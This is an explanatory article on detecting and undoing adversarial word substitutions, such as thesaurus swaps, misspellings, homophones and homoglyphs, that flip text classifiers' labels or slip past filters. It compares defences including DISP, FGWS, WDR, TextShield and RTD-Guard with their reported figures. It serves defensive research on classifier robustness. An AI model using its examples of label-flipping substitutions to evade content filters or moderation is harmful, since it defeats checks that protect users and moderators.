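# Restoring the original text after adversarial word substitution

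## Adversarial word substitution and what it means to undo it

Adversarial word substitution means replacing words or characters in a text to cause errors in a language model or classifier while keeping the intended meaning clear to human readers. Restoration means finding the altered words and replacing them with the originals. Much of the research concerns text classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews.

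In *CHECKHARD*, Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) describe an automated attack on a classifier that had labelled the film review "A warm, funny, engaging film" as positive. The program first replaced "funny" with "laughable", which left the label positive, and then replaced "engaging" with "charter", which turned it negative. The result, "A warm, laughable, charter film", reads oddly, but the program took both replacements from a thesaurus, and "charter" is related to "engage" because one can engage or charter a boat.

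In a well-known Chinese pun, people write 焦虑 ("anxiety") as 蕉绿 (literally "banana-green"), which has exactly the same pronunciation, as Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Wang (2024), in *Office workers are going bananas to relieve anxiety*, reported on young Chinese who ripen green bananas on their desks to relieve stress, and Language Log's *Green bananas* (2026) describes Chinese students who call a worrier a "green banana". These uses aren't attacks, but other people make such swaps to get past a filter. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), for example, examines customers who disguise their complaints in online reviews. A program that looks for 焦虑 misses 蕉绿 whatever the writer's motive.

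### How one word can flip a label

The simplest text classifiers add up evidence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe one that turns a review into a few numbers x (how many words from a list of positive words it contains, how many from a negative list, and so on), multiplies each by a learned weight w, and adds a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

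P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts the sum, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. The label is positive if the probability is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. In their worked example, a mixed review contains three positive words, each worth +2.5, and two negative words, each worth −5.0. With four smaller features and the constant, z is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70, so the label is positive. If an attacker replaces "great" in that review with a synonym missing from the positive list, z drops by 2.5 to −1.67 and the probability to about 0.16. The label becomes negative, though a reader would hardly notice the substitution.

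Newer classifiers learn their own features. BERT, a widely used model from 2019, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in that context. A small added component, the classifier head, converts one vector for the whole text into a score for each class. Changing a word therefore changes its own embedding and those of its neighbours, and the model may split a misspelt word into an unfamiliar sequence of pieces. These classifiers still have a boundary between labels, and some texts lie close to it.

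Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, describe an attacker who makes a few inconspicuous changes to a text X so that the classifier F gives the altered text Xₐ a different label, F(X) ≠ F(Xₐ). Nguyen-Son and colleagues also require the similarity between the two texts to stay above some threshold. An attack can satisfy its own constraints and still leave a reader puzzled, as "laughable, charter film" shows.

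An attack often needs to change only a few words. The thesaurus attack cut the accuracy of Nguyen-Son and colleagues' classifier from 81.9% to 4.5% on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. It changed one word in 49.7% of the altered sentences, two words in 30.9% and three in 12.6%.

### What a change leaves intact

If the reader is to follow, something of the original word has to survive, and whatever survives is a clue for the repair.

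| What survives | Example | Where to look for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "best" → "bets" | Words a letter or two away |
| Appearance | "warm" with a Cyrillic "а" | Characters of the same shape |
| Sound | 焦虑 → 蕉绿 | Words with the same pronunciation |
| Meaning | "engaging" → "charter" | Synonyms and related words |

The Cyrillic "а" is a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different computer code. The Chinese pair are homophones. Both are jiao1 lü4 in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, where the numbers mark the tones. Near-homophones sound slightly different. For example, 压力 (ya1 li4, "pressure") often appears online as 鸭梨 (ya1 li2, a kind of pear), which has the same syllables but one different tone. Some also swap similar consonants, such as z and zh.

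Real usage doesn't always fit these rows. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026), a study of a playful Chinese internet style, also sorts substitutions by sound, look and meaning, but its sound class alone includes emoji, digits, dialect and formulas. One of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested picks a replacement at random, so that "moviemaking at its best" becomes "moviemaking at its aggrandize". Since "aggrandize" gives no clue to "best", only the rest of the sentence can help recover the original, and a human reader has little advantage over a machine.

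It also matters whether the altered form is a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, separate non-word errors, such as "graffe" for "giraffe", from real-word errors, such as "piece" for "peace". A dictionary lookup can detect "graffe", but any word in a sentence might be a real-word error. Of the examples above, 蕉绿 is not a word of standard Chinese, while 鸭梨, "bets" and "charter" are all in the dictionary.

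### What a masked language model contributes

Many restoration systems rely on a masked language model, which learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known example. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how it is trained. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in ordinary text at random, blanks out 80% of those, replaces 10% with random words (so that "lunch was delicious" might become "lunch was gasp"), and leaves the other 10% unchanged. For each picked position, the model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original token. Predicting the original tokens behind the random replacements is already a crude form of restoration, although an attacker chooses words to mislead rather than at random.

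Context alone may not be enough to identify the original word. In "A warm, laughable, ___ film" the blank could hold "engaging", but "charming", "little" or "French" would fit too, and one of the surrounding words is itself a substitution. Zhou and colleagues report an example in which their system hid the misspelling in "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", predicted the missing word from its neighbours, and filled in "that". The letters it had discarded would have been enough to identify "disappointment". A good repair uses the context to judge which words fit and the altered word to judge which words it could have replaced.

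### Three steps: find, propose, choose

Spelling checkers have combined the two kinds of evidence since about 1990. Given "graffe", the textbook method first checks the dictionary and finds no such word. It then lists real words with similar letters: "giraffe", "graf", "gaffe", "grail", "craft". Finally, it ranks them by how close they are in spelling, how common they are and how likely they are in the context.

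Restoration follows the same steps. The defence first finds the altered words, flagging "laughable" and "charter" while leaving "warm" and "film" alone. It then draws up a candidate pool for each flagged word, the set of possible original words or characters. For "charter", a thesaurus might offer "hire", "rent", "engage" and "engaging". The last step is to choose one of these candidates.

For 蕉绿, the pool would contain characters read as *jiao* and *lü*, perhaps in any tone, and the answer would be chosen from their combinations. Ma and colleagues give two examples of wrong answers, 交律, which sounds right but is not a word, and 交友 ("to make friends"), a real word with the wrong sound. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of new Chinese expressions, gives language models similar instructions for decoding number puns: fit the sentence, stay close in sound and length, and prefer the most common expression.

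Some systems find disguised words and propose the originals in one step. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) starts with a list of target words and a homophone graph, which links characters that sound alike, and searches the text for possible disguised forms of the listed words. Each match already has a proposed original, so the remaining step is to filter out false matches.

The comparison with spelling checkers is imperfect because a typist's slips follow habits, which a checker can learn from lists of past errors, while an attacker keeps the changes that work. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can look for changes whose original words are missing from the pool.

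### The arithmetic of a repair

For one altered word, the three steps multiply:

P(restored) = P(found) × P(original in pool, given found) × P(chosen, given in pool)

The middle factor is pool coverage, the share of altered words whose original is in the pool, counted here only among the words the defence has found. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence finds 95% of altered words, its pool contains the original for 90% of those, and it chooses correctly 90% of the time when the original is there. It then restores 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 of the altered words, so nearly one in four stays wrong.

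No later step can make up for an earlier loss. If the original word is not in the pool, even a better language model in the last step cannot choose it. With these figures, perfect choice would raise the result only to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. If the pool held only half the originals, the limit would be about 0.48.

Fully restoring a text is harder when several words have been altered. If this hypothetical defence restores each word independently with probability 0.77, its chance of restoring all three altered words in a text is 0.77 cubed, or about 0.46. With the mix of one-word, two-word and longer changes that Nguyen-Son and colleagues found on SST-2, it would recover every altered word in roughly 62 to 65% of the sentences.

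Independence is a simplifying assumption, though. Altered words are part of each other's context, so a mistake in restoring one can cause a mistake in the next, and a success rate measured on texts with one change will probably be too high for texts with three. On the other hand, if failures cluster in a few difficult texts, more of the remaining texts are fully restored than the cube of the success rate suggests.

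The formula also leaves out the unaltered words. A defence may over-correct by changing some of them, a long-standing problem with spelling checkers, which tend to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with common ones. In a twenty-word text with three altered words, a defence that wrongly changes 1% of unaltered words leaves the other seventeen intact about 84% of the time. Multiplying by this figure lowers the chance of recovering the exact original text from 0.46 to about 0.38.

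### The word, the meaning and the label

So far, "restored" has meant that the original word is back. Researchers also use this or a similar term when the original meaning is back, or when the classifier gives the correct answer again. A defence can score well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

In the strictest tests, an answer is correct only if it matches the original exactly. Ma and colleagues use this standard, and so does *Phun-Bench* (2026), which contains 1,098 Chinese idioms. Each idiom is rewritten in characters that sound the same but make no sense together, so the model has to work from sound. By this standard, 压力 ("pressure") is a wrong answer for 蕉绿, which stands for 焦虑 ("anxiety"), even if it is close to what the writer felt.

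Tests of meaning give credit for near matches. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a study of scrambled spelling, scores how similar a model's internal representation of a scrambled word is to that of the original. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) accepts a repair if it resembles the altered text in form, has the same meaning, no longer triggers the attack detector and gets the correct label, even if the writer's original word is missing. One of the paper's repair methods replaces randomly selected words with synonyms, much as an attacker would.

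Label recovery, which means getting the classifier's correct answer back, is an even weaker goal. Restoring only "engaging" in the film review gives "A warm, laughable, engaging film", the halfway text from the attack. The classifier had labelled that text positive, so the correct label returns even though "funny" has not been restored. Nguyen-Son and colleagues' own defence tries many replacements for each word in turn and, if enough of them change the label, takes a vote among the changed labels, without having to choose a single replacement. With a second classifier adding its votes, this raised accuracy on the attacked SST-2 sentences from 4.5% to 95.6%. Their method treats identifying the altered words as a separate task, because other uses of the text, such as summarisation or opinion mining, depend on knowing which words to distrust.

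Restoring every original word, and changing nothing else, also restores the meaning and the classifier's original label, whether or not that label was correct. But recovering the meaning or the label doesn't guarantee that the original words are back. Zhou and colleagues built their system on the assumption that a word of similar meaning is enough for a correct label. Their system replaced "orignal" with "imaginative" in "a very orignal artist", and the review was still classified as positive. But it also replaced "funtny" with "silly" in "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", and that positive review was classified as negative.

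The assumption also looks doubtful in principle, since synonym attacks succeed by finding a word of similar meaning that changes the label. But such words seem to be exceptions, which supports the assumption. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues replaced "charter" with other similar words, the label often went back to positive. Recovering the label may be enough for a spam filter, but not for a moderator who has to judge what somebody actually wrote.

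### Repairing the text or retraining the classifier

Restoration changes the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. The main alternative, adversarial training, adds altered texts to the classifier's training data so that it learns to label them correctly. This requires retraining every classifier one wants to protect, which takes a lot of computation for large models. It also doesn't repair the text, so a search engine or translation program that processes it later still receives 蕉绿. A single restoration step can serve all of these programs, but they also receive its mistakes.

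Zhou and colleagues compared adversarial training with their repair system, using BERT as the classifier. On attacked SST-2 sentences, accuracy was 63.5% with no defence, 77.9% after adversarial training and 80.8% with the repair system, which reached 85.0% when a spelling checker was run on the text first. Both defences lowered accuracy on longer, unaltered film reviews, from 94.3% for BERT alone to 93.8% with the repair system and 90.0% after adversarial training.

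## Finding the words that were changed

Detectors find substitute words by looking for one or more signs that substitution tends to leave. The new word may fit badly into its sentence, be rarer than the word it replaced, or have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output.

Some detectors flag individual words, which is what restoration needs. Many others only judge whether a text as a whole contains an attack, and most published scores measure that easier task. Either way, researchers report precision (the share of flagged items that really were altered), recall (the share of altered items that the detector flagged) and F1, which combines the two:

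F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### DISP: words that do not fit their context

The repair system that Zhou and colleagues compared with adversarial training is called DISP, from "learning to discriminate perturbations". It has three parts.

DISP looks for altered tokens with a discriminator, a BERT model that computes 768 numbers for each token in its context. A small classifier on top turns these numbers into two scores, one for "altered" and one for "unaltered". DISP flags the token if the "altered" score is higher, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability. Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on ordinary reviews, making new alterations in every round with both misspellings and whole-word replacements.

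The embedding estimator then estimates the original word's meaning. It takes the two tokens on either side of a flagged token, puts a mask in the middle, and passes these five tokens to a second BERT model. This model outputs 300 numbers, an estimate of the original word's embedding, instead of predicting a word. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true embedding, which comes from fastText, a public collection.

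Finally, DISP uses a nearest-neighbour search to find the word whose embedding is closest to the estimate, and puts that word into the text. Comparing the estimate with every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so DISP links similar embeddings in a graph and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the estimate. The candidates are in effect the whole vocabulary, and the spelling of the altered word does not affect the choice.

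Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on SST-2, whose sentences average 19 words, and on IMDb, a collection of film reviews averaging 262 words. They used five kinds of change, made 50 altered versions of each text, and kept one that changed the classifier's answer if there was one. These are the discriminator's scores for individual tokens, in per cent:

| Change | SST-2 precision | SST-2 recall | IMDb precision | IMDb recall |
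|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 97.3 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 50.7 |
| Letter deleted | 90.7 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 48.9 |
| Two letters swapped | 95.5 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 50.0 |
| Random word | 84.1 | 65.0 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Word with a similar embedding | 48.3 | 55.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |

Substitutes that resemble the original word are the hardest to find, presumably because they fit the sentence best. In the long reviews, DISP found only a fifth of them, and four out of five of its flags were wrong. Some of these false alarms are due to the length of the reviews. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unaltered words makes about 0.2 mistakes in a 19-word sentence and 2.6 in a 262-word review.

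DISP raised the classifier's accuracy on the attacked IMDb reviews from 85.7% to 93.1%, although its discriminator found only 42% of the altered tokens. How often a classifier recovers the correct label is therefore a poor guide to how many altered words the detector found.

### Thin context and several changes

DISP's worst replacements come from its narrow window. When it replaced "disapponitment" with "that", the estimator's context was little more than "word", a colon and a full stop, which almost anything can follow.

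Several changes in one sentence cause a different problem, because the window around one altered word may contain others. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", one of the four neighbours of "funtny" is also misspelt. DISP restored "painfully" but turned "funtny" into "silly" and "gbad" into "one". If an attacker changes three words at random in a twenty-word sentence, an altered word away from the ends has a 39% chance of having at least one other among its four neighbours.

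DISP lost more accuracy from altered words it missed than from bad replacements. Zhou and colleagues ran a version that inserted the true original wherever the discriminator had flagged an altered token. On attacked SST-2 sentences, this raised accuracy from 80.8% to 84.3%, compared with 92.3% on unaltered sentences. Perfect replacements would therefore recover only 3.5 of the 11.5 points lost to the attack, and the other 8 come from changes that the discriminator never flagged.

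DISP did much worse on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. A single change per sentence cut BERT's accuracy there from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it only to 55.0%. Replacing a word with one of similar meaning can preserve the sentiment of a review but may well make a sentence ungrammatical.

### FGWS: words that are too rare

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, used a simpler signal, word frequency, after noticing that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. One of the attacks they studied, PWWS, picks synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet and starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output. On IMDb, the words it replaced had occurred about 990 times on average in the training data, and the substitutes about 150 times, even leaving out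 those that had never occurred. (These averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very common words.) On SST-2 the gap was smaller, about 120 occurrences against 55.

Their method, FGWS, works as follows. Let φ(x) be the logarithm of the number of times word x occurs in the classifier's training data.

1. Every word with φ(x) below a threshold δ is a suspect.
2. For each suspect, FGWS collects its WordNet synonyms and its six or eight nearest words in a set of embeddings, and picks the most frequent of them. If that word is more common than the suspect, it takes the suspect's place.
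3. The classifier f then labels the original text X and the changed text X′. If y is the label it gave X, FGWS reports an attack when f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ, that is, when confidence in y has dropped by more than γ.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by trying different values on attacked validation texts, and set γ so that at most 10% of unaltered validation texts would be flagged as attacked.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which changed the label from positive to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", restoring the original text. Confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%, a large enough drop for FGWS to flag the altered text as adversarial. DISP produced "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". It missed "odoriferous", replaced "impertinent"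 with the wrong word and changed "a", which the attack had not altered, but the label still returned to positive.

With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the classifier, FGWS caught 76.4% of the PWWS texts on IMDb and raised false alarms on 9.3% of unaltered ones (F1 82.3%). DISP caught 66.2% at almost the same false-alarm rate. On SST-2, where the frequency gap is smaller, FGWS caught 65.6% and DISP 59.6%. Applying the substitutions to every unaltered text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2, but these needless replacements would still be errors in a restored text.

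FGWS's obvious weakness is a substitute as common as the original word. When Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes of equal frequency, the smaller choice of words made the attacks much weaker, but it remained unclear whether FGWS could catch the remaining ones. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) later tested FGWS on BAE, an attack that uses a masked language model to find words that suit the context. FGWS caught 44.0% of the attacked texts in a collection of news articles and just 18.5% in one of short film reviews. It also isn't designed for misspellings, which are rare enough to count as suspicious but usually have no thesaurus entry.

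### Words that carry the label

An attack succeeds because a few substitutes push the classifier over a boundary, so those words should have an unusual influence on the answer. Mosca and colleagues measure that influence by replacing each word in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word. The classifier's raw score for a class, before conversion into a probability, is called a logit. If y* is the label of the full text, the score for word xᵢ is

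WDR(xᵢ) = logit of y* without xᵢ − highest logit of any other class without xᵢ

A negative value means that removing the word changes the label. In one example, an attack turned "the worst trash" into "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" into "a silly joke", and the classifier labelled the bad review as positive. Removing "tough" gave −3.64 and removing "silly" gave −2.75, while removing "absolutely" gave 0.79 and didn't change the label. In the unaltered review, even removing "worst" gave 3.43.

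The final detector, also called WDR, is a set of decision trees that uses the scores of all the words, sorted by size, to classify the whole text. When trained and tested on PWWS attacks on IMDb, it reached an F1 of 92.1%, against 89.5% for FGWS. The same detector scored only 68.5% on BAE attacks on the short film reviews.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, estimate influence without removing anything. They compute each word's saliency, which is how strongly the classifier's confidence in its label would respond to a small change in the word's embedding:

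rᵢⱼ = ∂Fⱼ(X) / ∂wᵢ

Here Fⱼ(X) is the confidence in label j and wᵢ is the embedding of word i. TextShield (2023) calculates saliency in four ways. The first uses the plain gradient above, the second keeps only its positive parts, the third compares the text with a neutral reference input, and the fourth adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero embedding to the word's own. A separate small network processes each set of values, and a final layer combines their outputs to predict whether the text was attacked. The training data contained 2,000 attacked and 2,000 unaltered sentences per class, but none of the attacked sentences came from the attack used in the test.

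With BERT as the classifier, the detector's F1 ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% across three datasets (AG News, IMDb and Yelp restaurant reviews) and four attacks (PWWS, two genetic algorithms, and TextFooler, which replaces the most important words with synonyms). F1 fell to about 85% on an attack that changes how characters look and to 77–81% on attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

If the detector reports an attack, a corrector picks the words to replace. Using the absolute values R of the plain gradient, it suspects word i when

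Rᵢ > Rₘᵢₙ + β(Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ)

and replaces each suspect with its most frequent synonym. The best value of β was 0.4. If the saliencies in a text run from 0.1 to 0.6, for example, every word above 0.3 is a suspect. By this formula a higher β gives fewer suspects, though an appendix to the paper describes the effect the other way round.

On AG News texts attacked with TextFooler, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 89.5%, and on unaltered texts it fell only from 94.6% to 94.0%. On IMDb, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 86.5% on attacked texts but fell further on unaltered ones, from 92.3% to 88.3%. Selecting suspect words by low frequency instead of saliency lowered accuracy on attacked texts by 7 to 11 points. All these scores measure label recovery, and Shen and colleagues didn't report how often the original word was restored.

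The correction rule's threshold depends on the highest saliency in the text, so at least one word always exceeds it unless all the values are equal. After a false alarm, the rule may therefore change the most influential word of an unaltered text, such as "funny" in a favourable film review.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors combine these signals. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks words by saliency, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. The average movement was about 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. A trained network then classifies the text as attacked or unaltered based on the pattern of saliencies and movements.

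Tuck and Verma tested GPS on two newer classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with three collections and three attacks. Its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, while that of TextShield (2023) ranged from 73.1% to 91.7%. They rebuilt TextShield (2023) from its description because they found no official code, so their version may be weaker than the original. GPS mostly coped with kinds of attack missing from its training data. Its F1 was between 83.9% and 91.5% in five of six such tests, but only 64.9% when it was trained on misspellings and tested on substitutes chosen by BERT.

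Oddly, average movement separated attacked from unaltered texts almost as well when random words were masked as when the most salient ones were. The instability seems to belong to the attacked text as a whole, so it does little to identify which word to repair. Saliency is more useful for that. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the 20 most salient words included more than 80% of the altered ones. But even with six altered words, at least 14 of those 20 would be unaltered, and a restoration system would have to leave them alone.

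Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, return to words that don't fit their context. They use ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles an attack. One network fills masked positions with plausible words, and another learns to tell which tokens are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network as it is, without any attacked texts for training. It masks the five most suspicious tokens and reports an attack if

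(confidence before − confidence after)² > 0.09

which means that confidence in the original label has changed by more than 0.3.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of attacked texts across AG News, IMDb and Yelp, with four attacks tested on each dataset. WDR caught at least 91.4%, and FGWS between 62.1% and 91.0%. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, caught between 13.9% and 69.5%. None of the four attacks was designed to evade RTD-Guard, so these figures don't show how well it would detect attacks that were.

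Zhu and colleagues also explain why saliency causes false alarms. In an attacked text the most salient words are often the substitutes, but in an ordinary text they are the words that carry the meaning, so masking several of them can change the label of an unattacked review. The words that ELECTRA rates least natural in ordinary text are more often names, rare terms and connecting words, which matter less to the label. Masking them is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm, but a restoration system that replaced them would be replacing correct names.

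RTD-Guard's examples show that a method can detect an attack without correctly identifying the altered words. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, an attack had changed 11 words, turning "medal" into "decorating" and "Wednesday" into "Domingos". RTD-Guard masked five of them, which returned the label to "Sports" with 98% confidence but left the other six in the text. In another report, only two words had been altered, and RTD-Guard used two of its five masks on the remains of a garbled apostrophe. A method that always masks the same number of words will usually mask too many or too few.

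The method also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the text's language, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the current detector doesn't work reliably across languages.

### Detecting first or testing every word

DISP and the corrector in TextShield (2023) first identify words that may have been altered, then repair only those. The alternative is to consider a replacement at every position, with the option of keeping the current word. This avoids missing altered words at the detection step, but it increases the risk of replacing words that were never altered.

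On IMDb, the spelling checker that Zhou and colleagues compared with DISP caught 93.7% of the words with an inserted letter, while DISP caught 50.7%. But across all five kinds of change, only 2.7% of the words the checker flagged had been altered, which is about 36 false alarms for every altered word found. The checker also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 94.3% to 91.9%. False alarms are a bigger problem when most incoming texts contain no attack.

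Testing every word can also be slow. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, WDR, which runs the classifier once for each word, took 384 seconds to check 2,444 short news texts. RTD-Guard, which runs it twice per text, took 35 seconds. A masked language model avoids this delay because it can score replacements for all positions in one pass. A defence that only looks for disguised forms of words on a fixed list can skip most of the text.

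The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Chinese spelling correction, where a typical task is to change 金子塔 ("golden tower") back to 金字塔 ("pyramid"). A BERT model trained for this task predicts the right character at every position, which is usually the one already there. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT*, found that such a model too often left errors unchanged. They added a detector that estimates the probability pᵢ that character i is wrong, and blended the character's embedding eᵢ with that of the mask:

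e′ᵢ = pᵢ · e_mask + (1 − pᵢ) · eᵢ

If pᵢ is 0.9, the corrector receives mostly mask and has to rely on the context, while at 0.1 the character stays almost intact. On a collection of news headlines, this "soft masking" raised the F1 for correction from 53.8% to 55.2%. But fully masking every character whose error probability exceeded 0.95 gave an F1 of 52.7%, slightly worse than with no detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 reduced F1 to 44.9%, and at 0.7 it was 27.7%. A lower threshold catches more errors, but it also erases more correct characters, and any clues the wrong ones gave about the originals.

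Better training may make the separate detector unnecessary. *Mask the Correct Tokens* (2022) describes hiding some of the correct characters during training, so the model has to learn from them too. With this change, the plain BERT corrector that tests every character beat all the other systems compared, including soft masking with the same training, on two standard test sets. These tests contain ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, and an attacker may choose substitutes that look more natural than a learner's errors. The results still suggest that a defence should treat suspicion as a matter of degree and keep the altered word available when it looks for the original.

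## Candidate pools for alphabetic text

In alphabetic text, candidate replacements for a suspect word can come from similar spellings, similar-looking characters, a thesaurus, word embeddings or the rest of the sentence. A pool that works well for undoing misspellings is nearly useless for undoing synonym substitutions.

### Words a few edits away

The simplest pool contains every dictionary word within a fixed edit distance of the suspect word. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. The version most often used for spelling counts four kinds of change: inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, and swapping two adjacent letters. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "acress", a misspelling one edit away from six English words.

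| Edit to "acress" | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert t after c | actress |
| Delete a | cress |
| Swap a and c | caress |
| Replace r with c | access |
| Replace e with o | across |
| Delete either s | acres |

A program can find these words by trying every edit and keeping the results that are in its dictionary. A six-letter word allows 6 deletions, 5 swaps, 150 replacements and 182 insertions (26 letters in each of 7 places), for a total of 343 edits. Allowing two edits means editing each of those 343 results again, which gives about 127,000 combinations, many of them duplicates.

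The National Library of Medicine's *Candidate Generators*, part of the documentation for the spelling corrector CSpell, reports how often such pools contain the correct word. Of 468 misspellings in CSpell's training texts, 67.7% were one edit away from the correct word, 91.2% were within two edits and 96.4% were within three. The furthest was seven edits away.

Those mistakes were accidental. An attacker who changes one letter stays within the same limits, but one who scrambles a word or scatters symbols through it can easily exceed them. Edit distance does not help with synonyms. For example, "charter" is seven edits from "engaging".

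### A larger pool and a harder choice

The National Library of Medicine's *Spelling (1-to-1) Candidates* includes the misspelling "cort", for "caught". The words one edit away include "court", "cart", "cost", "coat" and "port", but not "caught", which takes four edits (replace o with a, replace r with u, insert g, insert h). Raising the limit to four adds "caught" to the pool, along with every word of four letters or fewer, since four edits can turn "cort" into any of them. In "she cort the ball", the context would rule out most of these words, but not "hit", "held", "lost" or "saw".

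The CSpell figures show how far a defence's accuracy can fall before a larger pool stops being worthwhile. A defence that chooses correctly 95% of the time when the original is in the one-edit pool restores 0.95 × 0.677, or about 64%, of the misspellings. With the two-edit pool, it restores more as long as it chooses correctly more than 70.5% of the time when the original is present. Moving from two edits to three allows a much smaller drop in accuracy. A defence that chooses correctly 85% of the time from the two-edit pool needs at least 80.5% from the three-edit pool to restore as many misspellings.

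Another way to find "caught" from "cort" is to compare sounds. Metaphone is a program that reduces English words to rough consonant codes. CSpell's documentation lists its codes as KRT for "cort" and KFT for "caught" (it treats the "gh" as an f, as in "laugh"). The codes differ by one letter, so a pool of words with similar codes could include "caught" without including every short word in the dictionary, though it would miss misspellings that change the sound.

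### Recognising scrambled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to predict the correct form of every word in a sentence. The network's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" produce the same input, as does any other rearrangement of the inner letters. The drawback is that "form" and "from" also produce the same input, so the network can tell them apart only by context.

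The network learned to correct added, missing or mistyped letters from film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues had misspelt at random. Its candidate pool is its whole vocabulary, which at first contained 10,000 words. That was too few, since 5.25% of the words in the test reviews had never occurred in the training reviews. When the network didn't recognise a word, the researchers tried leaving it unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second network with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

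Pruthi and colleagues misspelt nearly every word of four or more letters in the test reviews. When the small network didn't recognise a word, leaving it unchanged gave an error rate of 10.2%, and replacing it with "a" gave 10.6%. Passing it to the large network gave the lowest rate, 6.9%. Using the large network for every word gave 8.7%. Pruthi and colleagues suggest this rate was higher because the large network has more words to confuse and learned word frequencies from a different collection of reviews.

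A large vocabulary also gives an attacker more outputs to exploit. One well-chosen letter change per sentence cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The second network restored it to 73.0%, while replacing unrecognised words with "a" restored it to 75.0% despite recovering fewer words. Pruthi and colleagues measured how many different classifier inputs an attacker could produce by misspelling one word. With the second network, 14.7% of the misspellings led to distinct inputs, compared with 11.3% with "a".

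Substituting "a" is the worse choice for restoration because it discards the original word. It also caused over-correction in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where it replaced some correctly spelt names and lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89.0% to 84.0%.

### Look-alike characters

A homoglyph table maps look-alike characters to the ordinary letters they resemble. If "warm" contains a Cyrillic "а", the table gives only "warm", while edit distance gives both "warm" and "worm" because it treats the Cyrillic letter like any other wrong character. The difference grows with the number of replacements. A word with four look-alikes is four edits from the original, but a table can still convert the characters one at a time. *PhishGAN* (2020) similarly notes that edit distance, then the standard check for fake web addresses, fails on non-Latin characters.

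A simple table can't convert a character it doesn't list. If it works one character at a time, it also misses look-alikes made of two characters, such as "cl" for "d", an example from *GlyphNet* (2023). Digits are also a problem, because always changing "1" to "l" would damage real numbers.

Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Homoglyph Attacks with a Siamese Neural Network*, compared pictures of whole names instead of using the table. Their network learned to match "svch0st.exe", with a zero, to the similar-looking genuine Windows file name "svchost.exe". In principle this also works for lookalikes such as "cl" and "d", but it needs a list of genuine names to compare with. Such a list is easier to compile for system files than for ordinary prose.

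Large language models can do some of this conversion unaided. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models read many homoglyphs as the original characters, but that most of these models failed on one look-alike of the digit 7 that people could read easily.

### When one symbol could be several letters

In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested homoglyph restoration on real phishing emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. They found 26,591 sentences with look-alike characters and restored them by hand to get the correct answers. They also altered 298,989 ordinary sentences from the same emails, replacing each character with a probability of 20%. The full collection combines the two sets, so only about 8% of its altered sentences are real examples.

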